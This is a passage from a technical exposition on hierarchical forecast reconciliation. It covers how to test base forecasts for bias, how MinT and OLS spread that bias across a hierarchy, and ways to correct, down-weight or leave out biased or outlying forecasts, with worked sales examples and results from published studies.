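A diagonal matrix also avoids extreme adjustments. In a hierarchy with one total and its parts, if the total's forecast exceeds the sum of the parts' forecasts, a diagonal matrix always lowers the total and raises the parts, and each series' share of the gap is between 0 and 1. A full matrix can give a share below 0 or above 1, as in the example with two months of errors, where MinT(Sample) lowered the forecast for A. Such shares are sometimes correct, but when the record of errors is short, they are often due to noise.

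The case for a full matrix is strongest when one forecaster has information that the others lack. Nguyen and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which one forecaster had advance information, and MinT did far better than OLS. A diagonal matrix omits the correlations that show whose forecast to trust. A forecaster who expects such differences in information, and has a long enough record to measure them, loses a lot of accuracy by using OLS.

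## Checking whether the base forecasts are unbiased

The MinT formula uses only the variances and covariances of the forecast errors, so a forecaster has to check separately whether the errors average close to zero.

The weak version of the unbiasedness assumption, which is all that Principato and colleagues require, is that forecast errors average zero in the long run. The strong version, used by Wickramasuriya and colleagues and by Ando and Narita, is that errors average zero given everything observed so far. If the weak version fails, MinT spreads the bias across the hierarchy. If only the strong version fails, MinT misses improvements that the recorded data would allow.

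### Why separate histories are not enough

Most base forecasts come from models that use only the past values of the series being forecast. Such forecasts can satisfy the weak version of the unbiasedness assumption but fail the strong one, even when the bottom series are unrelated.

Suppose sales in regions A and B are unrelated. Region A usually sells 60 units, and 90 per cent of any departure from that level carries over to the next month. Region B usually sells 40, and only 10 per cent of a departure carries over. After a long run of normal months, A sells 70 and B sells 30. The total is still 100, so a forecaster who sees only the total forecasts 100 again. A forecaster who sees the regional figures expects 69 in A and 39 in B, or 108 in total. The forecast of 100 is 8 units too low on average in months like this one. In other months, forecasts based only on the total are too high, and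 over the years the errors average zero.

One series Granger-causes another if its past improves the best forecast that can be made from the other's own past. In this example, A Granger-causes T, although neither region helps to predict the other. Nguyen and colleagues point out that ideal forecasts made from each series' own history are conditionally unbiased only when no series in the hierarchy Granger-causes any other. They add that the simulation design in the 2019 MinT article meets this condition at a single point, and that real data are very unlikely to meet it.

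Forecasts computed from the recorded data fail the strong version whenever they do not add up, so no test is needed to show this. Tests are still useful for measuring how large and how predictable the errors are. They are also needed for judgemental forecasts and forecasts that use outside information, which can satisfy the strong version without adding up.

### How bias spreads

If a positive bias means that a forecast is too high on average, then

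```
bias after MinT = bias before − WU(UᵀWU)⁻¹ × average gap
```

In the sales example, WU is (2, −6, −2) and UᵀWU is 10. Suppose head office's forecast for T is 10 units too high on average and the regional forecasts are unbiased. The average gap is then 10, so on average MinT lowers T by 2, raises A by 6 and raises B by 2. The reconciled forecasts have biases of 8, 6 and 2. The sum of squared biases has risen from 100 to 104, and both regional forecasts are now biased.

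| Bias before (T, A, B) | Sum of squares | After MinT | Sum of squares | After OLS | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 100 | 8, 6, 2 | 104 | 6.7, 3.3, 3.3 | 66.7 |
| 0, 10, 0 | 100 | 2, 4, −2 | 24 | 3.3, 6.7, −3.3 | 66.7 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 100 | 2, −6, 8 | 104 | 3.3, −3.3, 6.7 | 66.7 |
| 10, 6, 4 | 152 | 10, 6, 4 | 152 | 10, 6, 4 | 152 |

MinT handles a bias in A well because A's forecast has a large error variance and therefore a low weight. It handles a bias in T badly because it gives T's forecast a high weight and closes most of the gap by adjusting A's forecast. OLS never increases the sum of squared biases, for the same geometric reason that it never increases the total squared error.

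In the last row, the biases add up across the hierarchy, as they would if everyone in the firm forecast too high by the same percentage. The forecasts then show no gap on average, and any mapping that satisfies SGS = S leaves the bias unchanged. MinT removes a bias completely only if the bias has the same proportions as WU, for example if T is 2 units too high, A is 6 too low and B is 2 too low.

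Fairly small biases can change the ranking of the methods. If only T's forecast is biased, MinT falls behind OLS once the bias exceeds about 1.7 units, and behind bottom-up, which ignores T's forecast, once it exceeds about 3.2. The standard deviation of T's forecast error is 3.3, so biases of this size would be hard to notice in any single month. With a bias of 10, the total mean squared error is 128 for the base forecasts, 127.6 for MinT, 91.3 for OLS and 34 for bottom-up.

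These figures assume that W contains variances around the average error. Nguyen and colleagues define the sample estimate of W using products of the raw errors, so it includes any bias. A bias of 10 would then raise the entry for T from 11 to 111, and MinT would give T's forecast very little weight. The remaining biases would be only 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and the total mean squared error would be 33.1. However, this works only if the bias is present in the errors used to estimate W, and in-sample residuals often don't show it.

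Forecasts can be biased because forecasters are optimistic or reluctant to contradict a target, but also because of how the forecasts are calculated. A forecaster who models the logarithm of sales and converts the forecast back gets a median, which is lower than the mean. If the errors on the log scale are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, the forecast is about 2 per cent too low.

*Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) describes a similar problem with proportions. It uses a Taylor approximation to show that MinT forecasts made on the logit scale, which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, become biased when converted back. For a proportion of 90 per cent and a variance of 0.5 on the logit scale, the approximation gives an average of about 88.2 per cent. The approximate bias is zero at 50 per cent, where the conversion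 curve is symmetric, although the paper concludes that any non-zero variance causes a bias.

### Which errors to test

The tests require errors from forecasts made before the outcomes were known. The forecaster can fit a statistical model to the first 60 months, for example, and forecast month 61, then add month 61 to the data, refit the model and forecast month 62. Continuing to month 100 gives 40 rolling out-of-sample errors. For judgemental forecasts, the firm needs an archive of the forecasts as originally made.

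In-sample residuals are a poor substitute for out-of-sample forecast errors because fitting a model often forces the residuals to pass the checks. In a least squares regression with an intercept, the residuals average exactly zero, and regressing the outcomes on the fitted values gives an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1. If every series has such a model, the difference between an aggregate's fitted values and the sum of its components' fitted values also averages exactly zero, because the outcomes add up. Three of the four checks below would therefore pass even if the forecasts were biased. Other types of model don't guarantee these results, but their residuals also tend to average close to zero.

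| Check | Calculation | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Mean of y − ŷ for each series | Mean is 0 |
| Average incoherence | Mean of Uᵀŷ for each aggregate | Mean is 0 |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz | y = α + βŷ + u for each series | α = 0 and β = 1 |
| Errors on all forecasts | y − ŷ = a + c₁ŷ₁ + … + c_mŷ_m + u for each series | a and every c are 0 |

The first two checks concern the weak version of the assumption. The regressions look for patterns that can remain when the errors average zero.

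### Average errors

To test whether an average error differs from zero, the forecaster divides it by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between records of the same length. If the true average is zero, the resulting t-statistic lies beyond about ±2 only 5 per cent of the time.

With 40 independent months and the W of the sales example, the standard errors are √(11/40) = 0.52 for T, 0.55 for A and 0.35 for B. If the forecast for A has been 1.5 units too high on average, the t-statistic is −2.7, which is strong evidence of bias.

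Errors in neighbouring months are often correlated, so 40 months contain less information than 40 independent observations. The Newey–West standard error allows for this:

```
(standard error)² = [γ₀ + 2 × sum of (1 − k/(L + 1)) γ_k] / N
```

The sum runs over lags k from 1 to L, N is the number of errors, γ₀ is their variance, and γ_k is the covariance between errors k months apart. If the correlation between A's errors is 0.5 at a lag of one month and halves with each further month, the true standard error is 0.95 instead of 0.55. The t-statistic is then −1.6, and the evidence of bias is no longer convincing.

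For monthly forecasts made six months ahead, L should be at least 5, because overlapping forecast periods make the errors correlated even when the forecasts are ideal. For one-month-ahead forecasts from recorded data, correlation between the errors suggests a problem. Last month's error is known when the next forecast is made, so the forecasts fail the strong version if that error helps to predict the next one.

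This check misses any bias that changes sign. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, studied half-yearly Korean inflation from 1999 to 2024. Earlier research had generally found the bank's forecasts unbiased. Seong and Lee separated the forecasts by whether inflation was below or above the bank's target when the bank made them. The forecasts for one and three quarters ahead tended to be too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above. Averaging the two groups hides much of this pattern.

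A firm can do the same by calculating average errors separately for months that follow strong sales and months that follow weak sales. It must sort the months by something known when the forecast was made. If it sorts them by the outcome, even ideal forecasts look biased, because months with unexpectedly low sales are months when the forecasts were too high. Seong and Lee mention a 2011 study by Kwark and co-authors, which found that forecasters overestimated Korean growth in recessions. That study used official recession dates assigned afterwards, so sorting by outcome may explain part of the result.

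A bias can also change over time, for example after a new manager takes over. Seong and Lee cite a framework by Rossi and Sekhposyan for testing forecasts under such instability.

### Average incoherence

The outcomes in a hierarchy add up, so if the base forecasts are unbiased, the gap between the forecast for a total and the sum of the forecasts for its parts averages zero. The forecaster can therefore test for bias as soon as there is a series of past forecasts, without waiting for any outcomes. This is especially useful for forecasts made several years ahead.

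In the sales example, the gap has a variance of 10. Over 40 independent periods, the standard error of its average is √(10/40) = 0.5. An average gap of 1 gives t = 2, at the usual threshold. If the gaps are correlated over time, the Newey–West formula applies too.

The unpredictable part of sales does not affect the gap, so this test stays as precise when sales are erratic. If sales in region A became so volatile that the error variance of T rose from 11 to 99, the standard error of T's average error would triple to 1.6. The standard error of the average gap would still be 0.5, provided that the forecasts themselves had not become worse.

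A significant average gap shows that at least one forecast is biased, but not which one. An average gap of 1 could come from T being 1 unit too high, A being 1 unit too low, or many other combinations of biases.

The test cannot detect biases that add up in the same way as the series, because they produce no gap. If the forecasts are too high by 10 for T, 6 for A and 4 for B, these biases will go undetected however long the record is. MinT also leaves them unchanged, so an average gap of zero means only that MinT does not change the average forecasts.

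Software already reports much of what this check requires. Nixtla's *Understanding and debugging hierarchical forecast reconciliation* describes an optional diagnostic report for its reconciliation tool. The report measures how incoherent the base forecasts were and how far reconciliation moved each level, and checks for negative values and remaining incoherence. None of the four questions the guide lists is about bias, but a user who saves the incoherence gaps in the base forecasts each month can calculate their average and its standard error.

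A firm should test the forecasts of the parts as well as the total, because errors in the parts can offset each other. The Atlanta Fed's *can two wrongs make a right* (2016) examines GDPNow, the bank's forecast of US growth, which is built from the components of GDP. For the fourth quarter of 2013, GDPNow underestimated the combined contribution of net exports and inventories by nearly 2 percentage points, but overestimates of the other components nearly cancelled this error. Because the components add up to the total by construction, checking the average gap between the total and their sum would also have missed the problem, which is visible only in the errors of the individual components.

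### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

In 1969 Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed regressing the outcomes on the forecasts:

```
y = α + βŷ + u
```

If the best-fitting line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the forecast needs no correction at any level. The usual test is a joint Wald test, which measures how far the estimates are from 0 and 1 relative to their sampling uncertainty. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies it to monthly inflation expectations, using Newey–West standard errors with 12 lags.

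Regressing actual sales on the forecasts can reveal errors that cancel on average. Suppose the forecasts for region A average 60, and the regression gives an intercept of α = 24 and a slope of β = 0.6. Sales then also average 24 + 0.6 × 60 = 60, so the forecasts are right on average. But when the forecast is 80, sales average only 72, and when it is 40, they average 48, so high forecasts tend to be too high and low forecasts too low.

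As this example shows, a rejection does not prove that the average error differs from zero. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, point out that α = 0 and β = 1 are sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary. The average error equals α + (β − 1) times the average forecast. In this example, it is 24 − 0.4 × 60 = 0.

A rejection does not disprove MinT's strong assumption either, if the forecasts contain random variation in judgement. Suppose the ideal forecast for A varies from month to month with a variance of 54, and the forecaster adds unrelated noise with a variance of 6. The errors still average zero whatever the recorded history, as MinT assumes. But high forecasts now tend to contain positive noise, so the slope is 54/(54 + 6) = 0.9. With a long enough record, the test will reject these forecasts even though they satisfy the assumption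 exactly.

The regression also fails to detect when a forecast omits useful information. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) shows this for quantile forecasts, which predict the level that the outcome will stay below with a given probability. In its simulations, the forecasts omitted a variable that helped predict the outcome, but the remaining coefficient was the best possible given that omission. The forecasts still satisfied the Mincer–Zarnowitz conditions. Adding the omitted variable to the regression revealed the problem, because its coefficient was not zero. In a hierarchy, the other series and their forecasts are the natural variables to add.

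### Regressing errors on all the base forecasts

The broadest check regresses each series' error on the base forecasts of every series. In the sales example, each regression has four coefficients, one for each forecast and an intercept:

```
y − ŷ = a + c₁ŷ_T + c₂ŷ_A + c₃ŷ_B + u
```

If forecasts are computed from the recorded data and are conditionally unbiased, these coefficients are zero in all three equations. Nguyen and colleagues use the same kind of regression to combine the information in the forecasts.

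However, this hypothesis is always false for incoherent forecasts. In every month, T's error minus the errors of A and B equals the gap with its sign reversed. Subtracting the coefficients in A's and B's equations from those in T's must therefore give −1 for T's forecast and +1 for each regional forecast, so the coefficients cannot all be zero. Rejecting the hypothesis shows only that the forecasts are incoherent, which the forecaster could already see, and MinT itself uses the gap to predict errors.

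A more useful test gives the gap its own coefficient and leaves it free:

```
error of A = a + ψ × gap + c₁ŷ_A + c₂ŷ_B + u
```

The hypothesis is now that a, c₁ and c₂ are all zero. The forecast for T is no longer needed because it equals the gap plus the two regional forecasts. T doesn't need its own equation either, because its a, c₁ and c₂ are the sums of those for A and B. If a, c₁ or c₂ is not zero, the errors follow a pattern that MinT would not remove, either a constant bias or a tendency to exaggerate.

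Random judgement can still distort this version slightly, as it does the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope. To test the strong assumption, a forecaster can replace the forecasts in the regression with recorded data, such as last month's sales in each region. Under that assumption, errors average zero whatever the history, so every coefficient on past sales should be zero, with or without noise in the forecasts. In the earlier example, where 90 per cent of a departure carries over in A and 10 per cent in B, this regression would show higher errors for T after a strong month in A.

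A regression of this kind cannot cover everything observed so far, because it tests only the variables and lags that the forecaster includes, and only for linear relationships. Seong and Lee found a bias that depends on whether inflation is above or below a target, so testing for it directly would require a variable for that condition.

### Many series and few months

A single test of all the series together sounds attractive, but it becomes weak quickly. The usual statistic for the average errors is

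```
N × (average errors)ᵀ W⁻¹ (average errors)
```

which has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom if all the forecasts are unbiased and W is known. Suppose that T's forecast is 1 unit too high on average in a record of 40 months, and the regional forecasts have average errors of zero. The joint statistic is 6.5, well short of the 7.8 needed at the 5 per cent level. The average gap alone gives t = 2, at the threshold. The joint test is weaker because it also has to allow for chance errors in directions where there is no bias.

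The difference grows with the size of the hierarchy. Nguyen and colleagues use tourism data with 112 series. With that many series, a joint test needs more than five times as many months as a single test aimed at the right combination of errors to detect the same bias 80 per cent of the time. If the single test needs 40 months, the joint test needs about 18 years. Even these figures hold only if W is known. If the forecaster has to estimate W and has fewer months than series, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so the forecaster cannot calculate the joint test statistic.

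If the forecaster tests each series separately at the 5 per cent level, about six of 112 unbiased forecasts will look biased by chance. To keep the probability of any false alarm near 5 per cent, the forecaster has to raise the threshold for t from about 2 to 3.5, and then needs about 2.4 times as many months to detect a given bias. Separate tests are still much better than the joint test when only one or two forecasts are biased.

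Short samples cause the most trouble when the errors are regressed on all the base forecasts. The forecasts of a total and its parts tend to move together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. With 120 months and 112 forecasts, the regression would explain about 94 per cent of the in-sample variation in the errors even if the forecasts had no predictive value. An F-test allows for this, but only seven degrees of freedom remain for estimating the noise.

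Two studies show how misleading the in-sample fit can be. Wickramasuriya simulated a hierarchy of 43 series with 100 months of data and reconciled the base forecasts with an unpenalised regression on all of them. When errors were positively correlated, the regression reduced the in-sample mean squared error by 87.5 per cent but raised the error in new data by 9.2 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues applied a regression of this type to the 112 tourism series, starting with 120 months of data. For one common type of base forecast, it raised the average squared error in new data by 341 per cent.

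For a large hierarchy, choosing a few tests in advance is better. Reasonable choices are the average error of the total, the average gaps at the highest levels, and the average errors of the series that matter most for decisions. A forecaster can also test the average error of a whole level, after dividing each series' errors by their standard deviation so that the largest series do not dominate. This test will detect a bias that runs in the same direction across many series, but it will miss biases that cancel within the level.

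When the record is short, failing to detect a bias is only weak evidence that the forecasts are unbiased. In the sales example, with 40 months of data, a test of the average error in T would miss a bias of 1 unit about half the time. A bias of 1.7 units, which is enough to make OLS more accurate than MinT, takes about 30 months to detect with 80 per cent probability. The firm should therefore look at the range of biases consistent with the data, as well as at whether the test rejects unbiasedness.

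### Published evidence

Formal tests of whether base forecasts in hierarchies are unbiased appear to be rare in the reconciliation literature. Spiliotis, Petropoulos and Assimakopoulos (2019) wrote in *Improving the forecasting performance of temporal hierarchies* that earlier studies had taken unbiasedness for granted and that it rarely holds in practice. They measured bias at six time scales, from monthly to annual, for 2,045 monthly series from two forecasting competitions, but ran no formal test.

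Bias was measured for each series as the absolute value of the average error over a forecast period of up to 18 months, divided by the average level of the series. Bottom-up forecasts from exponential smoothing had a bias of 11.1 per cent for monthly data and 9.2 per cent for annual data. Correcting the base forecasts for their typical in-sample error before reconciliation reduced the remaining bias by only 1.2 to 1.8 per cent.

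These figures do not show that the forecasts were biased in the long run. Each series had only one forecast date, so a single unexpected event early in the period could push all the later errors in the same direction. If a series follows a random walk whose monthly changes have a standard deviation of 5 per cent of its level, repeating the last value is an unbiased forecast, but it would still score about 10 per cent on the same measure. This may also help explain why the in-sample corrections did so little. Distinguishing bias from chance would require many forecast dates for each series.

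Economists have tested official forecasts much more often. According to Seong and Lee, in 2012 Komunjer and Owyang developed tests for several forecast errors at once, and later researchers applied them to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts. Those tests treat the forecasts as a group of related variables and do not examine whether a total and its parts are unbiased together.

National accounts come closest to a direct application. Júlio and Esperança compared the errors in OECD and IMF forecasts of GDP growth with the errors in forecasts of its expenditure components. One year ahead, both organisations overpredicted GDP growth because of errors in investment and net exports. Current-year forecasts were more accurate, but mostly because errors in the components cancelled, especially those in exports and imports. Testing only the current-year GDP forecasts would have missed these component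 errors.

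## Correcting or excluding biased forecasts while keeping the constraint

A forecaster who finds a bias can either subtract it before reconciling or keep the biased forecast and reduce its influence on the others. Both approaches work with mappings that satisfy SGS = S.

Suppose again that head office's forecast for T is 10 units too high on average, while the regional forecasts are unbiased. The total mean squared error then depends heavily on what the firm does:

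| Treatment | Total mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 128 |
| MinT | 127.6 |
| OLS | 91.3 |
| Leave out the forecast for T (bottom-up) | 34 |
| MinT with raw error products in place of W | 33.1 |
| Subtract the bias but do not reconcile | 28 |
| Subtract the bias, then apply MinT | 23.6 |

### Subtracting the bias first

The forecaster averages the past out-of-sample errors of each series, adds these averages ē to the new base forecasts, and reconciles the result:

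```
ỹ = SG(ŷ + ē)
```

In the sales example, the average error for T is −10, so correcting the bias lowers its forecast from 105 to 95. The forecast is now 5 below the sum of the regional forecasts instead of 5 above. MinT then returns 96 for T, 57 for A and 39 for B. Without the correction, it would have returned 104, 63 and 41.

Panagiotelis and colleagues tested this procedure on Australian tourism flows. Correcting the bias and then reconciling gave better forecasts than doing either alone. The table above shows the same ranking.

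With a fixed G, a forecaster can correct the bias before or after reconciling and get the same result, because SG(ŷ + ē) equals SGŷ + SGē, and SGē is the average error of the reconciled forecasts. When MinT is interpreted as a regression, the correction restores the intercept that MinT omits.

Wickramasuriya reports that Panagiotelis and colleagues also argued for keeping the constraint, because dropping it to deal with biased forecasts can lose the distance-reducing property of projections. That property does not depend on unbiasedness, so OLS reconciliation moves incoherent forecasts closer to the outcome even when their bias has been poorly corrected.

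A bad correction does more harm under MinT. If the correction leaves T's forecast r units too high or too low, the total mean squared error is

```
MinT:  23.6 + 1.04r²
OLS:   24.7 + 0.67r²
```

Subtracting 7 instead of 10 gives 33.0 with MinT and 30.7 with OLS. Subtracting 20 gives 127.6 and 91.3, the same as no correction. As with an uncorrected bias, OLS is more accurate when r exceeds about 1.7.

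Ordinary sampling error is much less of a problem. If the errors are independent from month to month, correcting all three series with averages over N months adds 23.6/N to MinT's mean squared error, for a total of 25.6 with 12 months of errors and 24.2 with 40. The correction adds the same amount when the forecasts are unbiased, so it helps only if the bias is large enough. If only T is biased, the bias must exceed about 1.4 units with 12 months of errors and 0.8 with 40. A significance test with 12 months of data would often miss a bias of 1.4, so waiting for a significant result can mean missing a useful correction.

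In-sample residuals often hide the bias, which may be one reason why the in-sample corrections by Spiliotis and colleagues removed so little.

### Bias from transforming the data

Forecasters often model the logarithm of sales because sales fluctuate more when they are higher. The logarithms of regional sales don't add up to the logarithm of total sales, so the forecaster has to convert the forecasts back to sales before reconciling them. The converted forecasts are too low on average.

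If the errors on the log scale are normal with standard deviation σ, multiplying the converted forecast by exp(σ²/2) removes the bias. Without assuming normality, the forecaster can multiply by the average of exp(residual) over past months.

This bias can make forecasts incoherent even when the forecasters agree. Suppose the ideal forecasts are 100 for T, 60 for A and 40 for B, and σ is 0.3 for each region but 0.22 for the total, because some of the regional noise averages out. The converted forecasts are 97.6, 57.4 and 38.2, so the total exceeds the sum of the regions by 2.0. MinT, using the mapping from the sales example, changes them to 97.2, 58.6 and 38.6. The regional forecasts improve, but the forecast for T moves further from 100. Applying the three multipliers first would have returned 100, 60 and 40, which already add up.

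A single multiplier for each series may not be enough. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) found that higher sales needed a stronger correction, so it made the multiplier a step function of predicted sales. This removed the bias in the original units and reduced the average percentage error. Subtracting a fixed number of units, as in the previous example, would work poorly for such data.

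*Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* argues that no unbiased estimator of a non-negative quantity exists, so MinT's unbiasedness assumption cannot hold for proportions and counts. The claim about estimators is too strong, because the average of a sample of counts is an unbiased estimator of the expected count, which is never negative.

The paper's own method avoids transformations. It adds up the forecast distributions of the parts, treated as independent, and then reweights the distribution of the sum until its mean equals the base forecast of the total. If A and B have Poisson distributions (a standard model for counts) with means of 60 and 40, their sum has a mean of 100, which the reweighting raises to 105. Negative counts remain impossible. But the regional means are still 60 and 40, so they do not add up to the mean for T, and the forecast for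 T keeps all of its bias.

### Raw or centred errors in W

A forecaster can estimate W from centred errors, measured from their average, or from raw errors, as Nguyen and colleagues do. Raw errors add the bias to the estimate:

```
average product of raw errors = W + (average error)(average error)ᵀ
```

With T's forecast 10 units too high, the matrix becomes

```
           T     A    B
     T  [ 111    6    3 ]
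     A  [   6   12    0 ]
     B  [   3    0    5 ]
```

The entries that determine the adjustments change from (2, −6, −2) to (102, −6, −2), and their divisor changes from 10 to 110. MinT now closes 93 per cent of any gap by moving T, 5 per cent by moving A and 2 per cent by moving B. For this month's gap of 5, the reconciled forecasts are 100.4, 60.3 and 40.1.

The formula treats a forecast that is always 10 too high the same as one that is 10 too high or 10 too low at random. It counts both as unreliable and gives them little weight. In regression terms, the line that predicts T's error from the gap must pass through the origin, so its slope reflects the average error as well as the monthly variation.

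This removes most of the bias but discards useful information. Head office's forecast is fairly good apart from its constant bias, with an error variance of 11. MinT now gives it almost no weight, so the reconciled forecasts have a total variance of 32.2 instead of 23.6. Less information is lost when region A has a bias of 10, because MinT already gave A's own forecast little weight. In that case, the total mean squared error is 25.8 with raw errors, compared with 47.6 with centred errors.

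Estimating W from raw errors does not help when the biases themselves satisfy the aggregation constraint. If the forecasts are 10 too high for T, 6 for A and 4 for B, multiplying the extra term in W by U gives zero, so the mapping does not change. The total mean squared error is 175.6 with either version of W, and subtracting the biases reduces it to 23.6.

The choice is easy to overlook because many authors use "sample covariance" for either matrix. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation*, for example, introduces W as the covariance matrix of errors with mean zero but estimates it from products of the errors without subtracting their mean. The two matrices agree when the recorded errors average zero, as in-sample residuals often do.

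### Estimating the bias jointly with the forecasts

Instead of making a separate correction, a forecaster can include the biases in the reconciliation model. Adding a vector of biases α to the 2011 regression gives

```
ŷ = Sβ + α + ε
```

The three sales forecasts alone cannot determine the five unknowns now in the model, two in β and three in α. A Bayesian model therefore adds a prior, a probability distribution for the biases before the forecaster sees the data.

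In *Forecasting Swiss Exports Using Bayesian Forecast Reconciliation*, Eckert, Hyndman and Panagiotelis (2019) developed a framework that estimates reconciliation biases explicitly. They applied it to 13,118 series of Swiss goods exports, grouped by destination and product category. A full error covariance matrix for that many series would have about 86 million distinct entries.

In their framework, forecasters can use prior judgement to give more or less weight to particular forecasts. In the sales example, suppose the firm trusts the regional forecasts to be unbiased but thinks T's forecast could be biased in either direction, with a standard deviation of 10. If the firm has no record of past errors, the uncertain bias adds 100 to T's variance. The best mapping is then the same as the one from raw errors in the previous subsection. That mapping therefore suits a forecaster who knows how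 large the bias tends to be but not its direction.

Past errors indicate the direction of the bias. If T's errors have averaged −10 over 12 months and the regional errors zero, the same prior gives an estimated bias of 9.95, nearly the full amount. A prior that assumes too little bias can leave much of it uncorrected. If head office assumes a prior standard deviation of only 1 for T's bias, the estimate falls to 6.6. The remaining 3.4 units of bias raise MinT's total mean squared error to about 36, which is worse than leaving out the forecast for T.

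Eckert and colleagues could also rule out negative forecasts, because a Bayesian model can assign zero probability to negative values and still return forecasts that add up. MinT can produce negative forecasts from positive ones. For example, with base forecasts of 51 for T, 60 for A and 1 for B, the gap is −10, and the mapping from the sales example gives 53, 54 and −1. This matters in practice because exports of one product to one country are often small.

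Eckert and colleagues found strong evidence that reconciliation improved accuracy as well as making the forecasts coherent. This finding covers reconciliation in general, including the existing methods they applied, so it does not show how much of the gain came from estimating the biases.

### Leaving out poor forecasts

Sometimes a forecaster does not know how to correct a bad forecast and would rather ignore it. Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya (2025), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection*, developed methods that choose which base forecasts to leave out. One of them solves this problem:

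```
minimise over G:   ½ (ŷ − SGŷ)ᵀW⁻¹(ŷ − SGŷ)
                   + λ₀ × (number of non-zero columns of G)
                   + λ₂ × (sum of squared entries of G)
subject to:        GS = I
```

The first term measures how far reconciliation moves the forecasts, with less weight on moves where errors are usually large. If this were the only term, MinT's forecasts would minimise it. λ₀ is the penalty for each base forecast used, and λ₂ discourages extreme weights. If a column of G is zero, the corresponding base forecast has no influence, but its series still gets a reconciled forecast because S still has a row for it.

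Counting columns makes the problem hard to solve for large hierarchies. A second method, the group lasso, penalises the size of each column instead. It is easier to compute but tends to keep more series. A third method keeps MinT's formula and adds an on/off variable for each series to include or exclude its forecast.

The constraint limits how many forecasts these methods can drop. Wang and colleagues prove that at least n columns must remain, and the remaining forecasts must be enough to rebuild the whole hierarchy. In the sales example, the program can drop any one of the three forecasts, but not two.

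It can also drop the wrong one. With λ₂ = 0, dropping a forecast means closing the whole gap by moving that series alone. The cost is half the squared gap times the series' diagonal entry in W⁻¹:

| Forecast left out | Entry with centred errors | Entry with raw errors | Total mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.161 | 0.009 | 34 |
| A | 0.124 | 0.086 | 226 |
| B | 0.258 | 0.203 | 234 |

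With centred errors, dropping A incurs the smallest loss, although T is the biased forecast. The reconciled forecast for A is then T minus B, which puts the entire bias of 10 into region A. A larger gap does not change the choice, because it raises all three losses in proportion. Choosing λ₀ by past accuracy could prevent the mistake by keeping all three forecasts, but it would not make the program drop T. With raw errors, the program drops T first.

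Wang and colleagues' simulations also show how much selection depends on W. They built a hierarchy of seven series, with a total, two regions and four bottom series, and deliberately worsened the base forecasts of one bottom series, AA. The table gives the change in average RMSE relative to the base forecasts, over the first four periods and 500 simulations:

| Matrix used for W | All forecasts | With selection | How often selection kept AA |
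|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | −2.5% | −5.2% | 79% |
| WLS, structural scaling | +2.0% | −2.0% | 90% |
| WLS, variance scaling | −12.6% | −17.3% | 19% |
| MinT(Sample) | −17.8% | −17.6% | 72% |
| MinT(Shrink) | −17.9% | −17.5% | 67% |

Selection dropped the bad forecast, AA, most often with variance scaling, where AA's large errors appear directly in W. OLS and structural scaling use no information about past errors, so selection usually kept AA. The two MinT versions already gave AA little influence, and dropping it did not improve them. Every method kept AB, the other series in region A, in all 500 simulations, because AA cannot be recovered from the other forecasts without AB.

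The method with switches never dropped any series when W was a full matrix, because of the constraint GS = I. After a series is switched off, the modified formula still satisfies this constraint if W is diagonal, but in general it does not if W contains covariances. With covariances, keeping every series is therefore usually the only permitted solution.

Wang and colleagues also applied their methods to Australian tourism and labour force data. The gains were clearest at higher levels of aggregation, at longer horizons and where the forecasting models were wrong. Selection also reduced the differences in accuracy between choices of W, so it is most useful when a forecaster must rely on OLS or a diagonal matrix. A variant without the constraint learns G from past outcomes and belongs with the methods of the next section.

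### Limiting the influence of outliers

MinT penalises the square of each adjustment, so it avoids making one large adjustment and spreads the gap over many series. If a single forecast is badly wrong, this spreads its error too. M-estimation, a family of methods from robust statistics, replaces the square with a loss that grows more slowly:

```
minimise:     sum over all series of ρ(|zᵢ|),   where z = W^(−1/2)(ỹ − ŷ)
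subject to:   Uᵀỹ = 0
```

If ρ is the square, the solution is MinT. The 2026 paper on M-estimation also tries the absolute value (least absolute deviations, or LAD) and Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small adjustments and linear for large ones. The paper sets the boundary at 1.345 times the estimated standard deviation of the residuals. Neither of these losses gives an explicit formula for G, so the program repeats a weighted version of MinT until the forecasts stop changing.

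LAD with equal weights can remove a bias completely, but only if the hierarchy has enough levels. Suppose that in the tree with two regions and five shops, T's forecast is 10 too high while the other seven forecasts add up. Keeping T would require raising a region and one of its shops by 10 each, a total absolute adjustment of 20. Lowering T by 10 requires a total of only 10. LAD minimizes this total, so it lowers T by 10 and leaves everything else unchanged. OLS leaves T 5.9 units too high and raises the shops' forecasts by a total of 5.9. In the smaller sales example, every way of dividing the single gap between lowering T and raising the regions gives the same total adjustment, so LAD does not determine a unique split.

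The M-estimation paper tested forecasts of series with occasional extreme errors, which is a different problem from constant bias. Its main simulations used a hierarchy of 13 series in which three of the nine bottom series had irregular errors. When these errors followed a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, LAD with equal weights reduced the average RMSE over 12 periods by 2.4 per cent, and MinT(Shrink) reduced it by 2.0 per cent. The two methods were almost equal when the errors followed a mixture of two normal distributions.

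It also used monthly tourism data with 105 distinct series. The changes in RMSE relative to base forecasts from exponential smoothing were:

| Method | Australia, 1 month ahead | Australia, 1–12 months | Regions, 1 month ahead | Regions, 1–12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | −0.5% | −0.4% | −1.3% | −1.1% |
| MinT(Shrink) | −6.3% | +7.1% | −11.4% | −0.1% |
| LAD, equal weights | −1.6% | −1.7% | −5.0% | −5.1% |
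| LAD, shrunk matrix | +131.8% | +180.0% | +56.7% | +122.9% |

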